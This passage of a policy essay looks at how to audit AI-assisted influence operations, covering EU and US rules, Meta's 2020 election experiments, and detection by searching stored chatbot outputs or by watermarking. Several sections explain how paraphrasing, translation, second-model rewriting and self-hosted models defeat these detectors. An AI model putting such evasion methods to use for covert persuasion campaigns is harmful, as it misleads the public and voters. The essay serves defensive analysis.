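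The proceedings won't produce this estimate, since the Commission is investigating whether TikTok managed the risk properly. SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024) lists two subjects of the investigation, the manipulation of TikTok's recommendations and its handling of political advertising. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Romanian journalists in October 2026 that evidence was now coming from other European elections too. That may strengthen the case against TikTok, but it also gives the Commission a reason to keep the case open. In September Nathalie Loiseau, who chairs the European Parliament's committee on protecting democracy, urged the Commission to publish what it had found, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026).

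### AI rules and what counts as an incident

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. It defines this as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting. This definition covers both mass campaigns and those aimed at a few hundred officials.

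Developers have to test a model for these abilities and report to the AI Office when they release the model. Officials could learn from these tests how persuasive a model is before an operator gets access to it. The public may see only a summary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since 2 August 2026.

The code's rules on serious incidents are less helpful. A developer has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. An influence operation qualifies most easily if it breaches a law that protects fundamental rights, and someone would have to make that legal argument within 15 days. The deadlines also don't shorten the detection delay, because they run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

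American state laws barely cover influence operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which cover dangerous thefts of models, loss of control, models that deceive their developers, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a short list of causes such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An anti-vaccine campaign like the Pentagon's could kill more than 50 people and not qualify, because persuading people to refuse a vaccine is not on the list.

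New York's RAISE Act has similar definitions and a shorter deadline. Neither law would have required a report on any of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, at least as Anthropic described them.

Illinois passed its own law in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditors will presumably check whether each company follows its own safety framework, the document explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. If so, they would examine influence operations only at companies whose frameworks mention them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and said it would address the problem through its usage rules and investigations instead.

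A small change to these laws would help more than a new audit. Legislators could require companies to report the month they first suspected an operation, the month they banned it, and whether they told the platforms. Voluntary threat reports usually leave out both dates.

### What voluntary access produced in 2020

Meta once gave outside researchers more access than any law required. In August 2020 it announced a joint project with academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, on how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's presidential election. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and Meta could not veto their conclusions.

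Meta altered the feeds of consenting users for about three months around the 2020 US election. One experiment replaced Meta's ranking with chronological order. Another removed reshared posts, and a third, with more than 23,000 Facebook users, cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third. Each changed what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on polarisation or most other political attitudes. The experiments tested feed design rather than a covert campaign, but they show that a platform can combine random assignment, exposure logs and surveys during a real election. Researchers needed that combination in studies of Russia's Internet Research Agency and didn't have it.

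The first four papers from the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study appeared on 27 July 2023, almost 33 months after the vote. A study that paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram before the election followed in May 2024. These delays are a reason for caution about prepared panels, because the interviews, logs and analysis plans were all in place before the election and the results still came too late for the 2022 midterms.

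The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom Meta did not pay. In a commentary in *Science*, published with the first papers, Wagner called the research rigorous and trustworthy but described the arrangement as "independence by permission". Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics could not ask for records they didn't know existed. Wagner did not recommend the arrangement as a model for future work.

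A later dispute gives an example. In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues reported, also in *Science*, that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed, so the control group saw less of it than usual. The comparison of the two feeds was still fair for those months but may not apply to Facebook at other times. An auditor with a log of every change to the ranking could have spotted this at the start.

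### American monitors that have closed

Researchers in the United States have lost much of the access and cooperation they had in 2020.

| Closed | Body or tool | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Most of the Stanford Internet Observatory | Joint investigations with platforms |
| August 2024 | CrowdTangle, a Meta tool | Near-live data on how public posts spread |
| December 2024 | The State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose successor closed in April 2025 | Exposure of foreign campaigns in other countries |
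| February 2025 | The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | Tips to platforms about foreign operators |
| February and March 2025 | Work on election disinformation at the cybersecurity agency CISA | Warnings to local election officials |
| From August 2025 | Most of the Foreign Malign Influence Center | Joint assessments by the intelligence agencies |

The Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, holds more data in some respects, but Meta admits mainly academic and non-profit researchers, so most newsrooms lost access. The closures most directly affect detection and disclosure. None of these bodies published estimates of effect.

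Nobody has measured how much longer operations now stay hidden, and because of truncation it is too early to tell.

### Checking old content against AI companies' records

Investigators who discover a network of fake accounts in 2026 may want to know whether a chatbot wrote its posts from 2024. Classifiers that judge a text by its style are unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in July 2023. It had recognised only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human writing. An AI company can do better by searching its records of past outputs for the text.

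An AI company would store its models' outputs, along with the time and account for each, and an auditor would submit suspicious posts. The company would first search for identical text, which is how OpenAI matched the Rybar network's comments. To find reworded text, it would convert each output and post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and look for the stored outputs closest to each post.

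In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this on a database of 15 million outputs. Their paraphrasing model cut the detection rate of one well-known style-based detector from 70 to 5 per cent. Searching the database still found 80 to 97 per cent of the paraphrased texts, while wrongly matching 1 per cent of human-written ones.

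A 1 per cent error rate is low enough for judging a network, though too high for judging a single comment. Among 500 comments by real people, the auditor should expect about five false matches, so chance can't explain 300.

A real archive would be far larger than 15 million outputs, so accidental matches would be more common. ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. Suppose the chance that an unrelated output closely resembles a given short comment is one in 100 billion. A search of a year's outputs, about 900 billion, would then return about nine false matches for every comment. If the auditor searched only the three days before the comment appeared, the expected number would drop to 0.075. The posting date is therefore almost as valuable as the text, which is another reason for platforms to preserve deleted posts.

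The records must also still exist when an investigator looks for them. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. In the port case, the investigator noticed the accounts after 11 months, so if the operator had deleted each chat after use, only about the last month of chats would have remained. A company can keep the outputs of suspicious accounts for longer, as Anthropic does, but that helps only with operators it already suspects.

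A watermark avoids the need for an archive, because the evidence is in the text itself. In the method of Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each new word. The model leans towards green words. Someone without the key notices nothing, but a person with it can count them. If a text has T words and g of them are green, the score is

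z = (g − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)

Human writing should score around 0. A score above 4 would occur by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 human texts. The table assumes that a watermarked text is 75 per cent green, and that paraphrasing reduces this to 55 per cent. (Models actually work with fragments of words, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Text examined | Score if unchanged | Score after paraphrasing |
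|---|---|---|
| One 25-word post | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| A 200-word article | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| 20 posts from one network, 500 words | 11.2 | 2.2 |
| 64 posts from one network, 1,600 words | 20 | 4 |

A single short post never contains enough text to reach the detection threshold, but a network's combined posts can. In a follow-up study, Kirchenbauer's team could still detect the watermark after people had heavily paraphrased the text, once they had about 800 word fragments to examine. Pooling posts works only if one watermarked model wrote most of them. Translating the text or having a second model rewrite it can remove the watermark altogether, and "Stop News" already translated its scripts.

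Google has built a watermark called SynthID into its Gemini models and tested it on nearly 20 million responses. OpenAI developed a watermark for text but did not release it, partly because people could easily defeat it by rewriting the text with another model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine, a requirement that started to phase in during August 2026.

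Searching AI companies' stored outputs and checking for watermarks both fail when operators download a model and run it themselves. No company has a record of those outputs, and the operators can delete the few lines of code that add the watermark. Posts may therefore be AI-generated even if a search finds nothing, because the searched companies' models may not have produced them or the companies may no longer have the record.

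Keeping outputs for years would also seriously intrude on everyone else's privacy. In 2025 an American court made OpenAI preserve chats that users had deleted, as potential evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, and later ordered it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Any archive kept for audits would attract similar demands. Storing only embeddings doesn't solve the privacy problem, because the text can often be recovered. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues reconstructed 92 per cent of short passages exactly from their embeddings (*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, 2023).

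A lookup service could also unmask dissidents. An Iranian who uses a chatbot to polish an anonymous article, or a pensioner who asks for help with an angry letter about a port, would produce the same kind of match as a propagandist. An auditor could reduce the danger by accepting only large sets of posts that already show signs of coordination, and by reporting how many matched without naming the accounts. Courts could decide separately whether to disclose the names.

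This kind of search would mainly help identify who ran an influence operation and when they started using AI. It could also give evaluators a more accurate list of the operation's posts.

### Paperwork, publicity and government power

Critics say that audits reward companies for producing documents, and the case against X supports them. X defended its advertising archive by citing its independent auditors' positive conclusion, but the same auditors had been unable to get into the archive through the interface that the law requires. They had also found the search results too difficult for an average user. The next year's audit gave no conclusions on any duty that the Commission was investigating.

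Risks can also persist through repeated assessments. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns scam adverts, a risk that Meta had identified but that remained largely unchanged through four annual assessments. The Commission thinks Meta did too little to detect the fake accounts behind the adverts. Meta can still contest this finding.

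The Commission found faults in X's advert archive by using it and by relying on researchers who had recorded real adverts and searched for them there. Auditors of influence operations could run a similar test. With a platform's agreement, they could create a harmless network of 50 fake accounts and record how many days the platform takes to remove it. Repeating this every year would measure the detection delay directly, which reviewing written policies cannot do. The test network would have to resemble current operations, or platforms would only get better at catching the test.

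Any duty to report influence operations risks spreading their false stories. Suppose a false story has reached 2,000 people, and news coverage of its exposure reaches a million. If one reader in 500 believes the story despite the debunking, the coverage creates 2,000 believers, as many people as saw the original. This is a reason to report small operations to platforms and regulators first and to the public after a fixed period, say six months. An open-ended period would be a mistake because reports could stay private too long, as Facebook's warnings to the Pentagon did for almost four years.

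The most serious objection is that governments will use these powers against opponents. ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026) calls the Digital Services Act a censorship law, and American officials made the same charge against the Global Engagement Center. "Censorship" is the wrong word for the decision against X, because the Commission did not order X to remove any post. Better archives and wider access also let more people see what is on the platform.

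The objection is stronger in the Romanian case because the state cancelled an election that an outsider was winning, and initially relied on evidence from its own intelligence services. The Commission's spokesman added to the objection by telling Romanian journalists that the Commission did not care who won elections, though it would prefer "a European party". Governments also run influence operations, and an official who can search AI companies' archives could find out whether anyone has noticed those of his own government.

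Secrecy makes all of this harder to judge. The Commission did not publish its decision against X, and the public could read it only because the House Judiciary Committee released it in January 2026. Fabbri points out that outside researchers could in principle have reproduced most of the evidence, so there was little commercial reason to hide it. Outsiders can't reproduce exposure logs, and there is more commercial reason to keep them private. The safer arrangement is to give independent researchers access to the logs, as Article 40 does, and to leave the power to remove posts or annul votes with other bodies.
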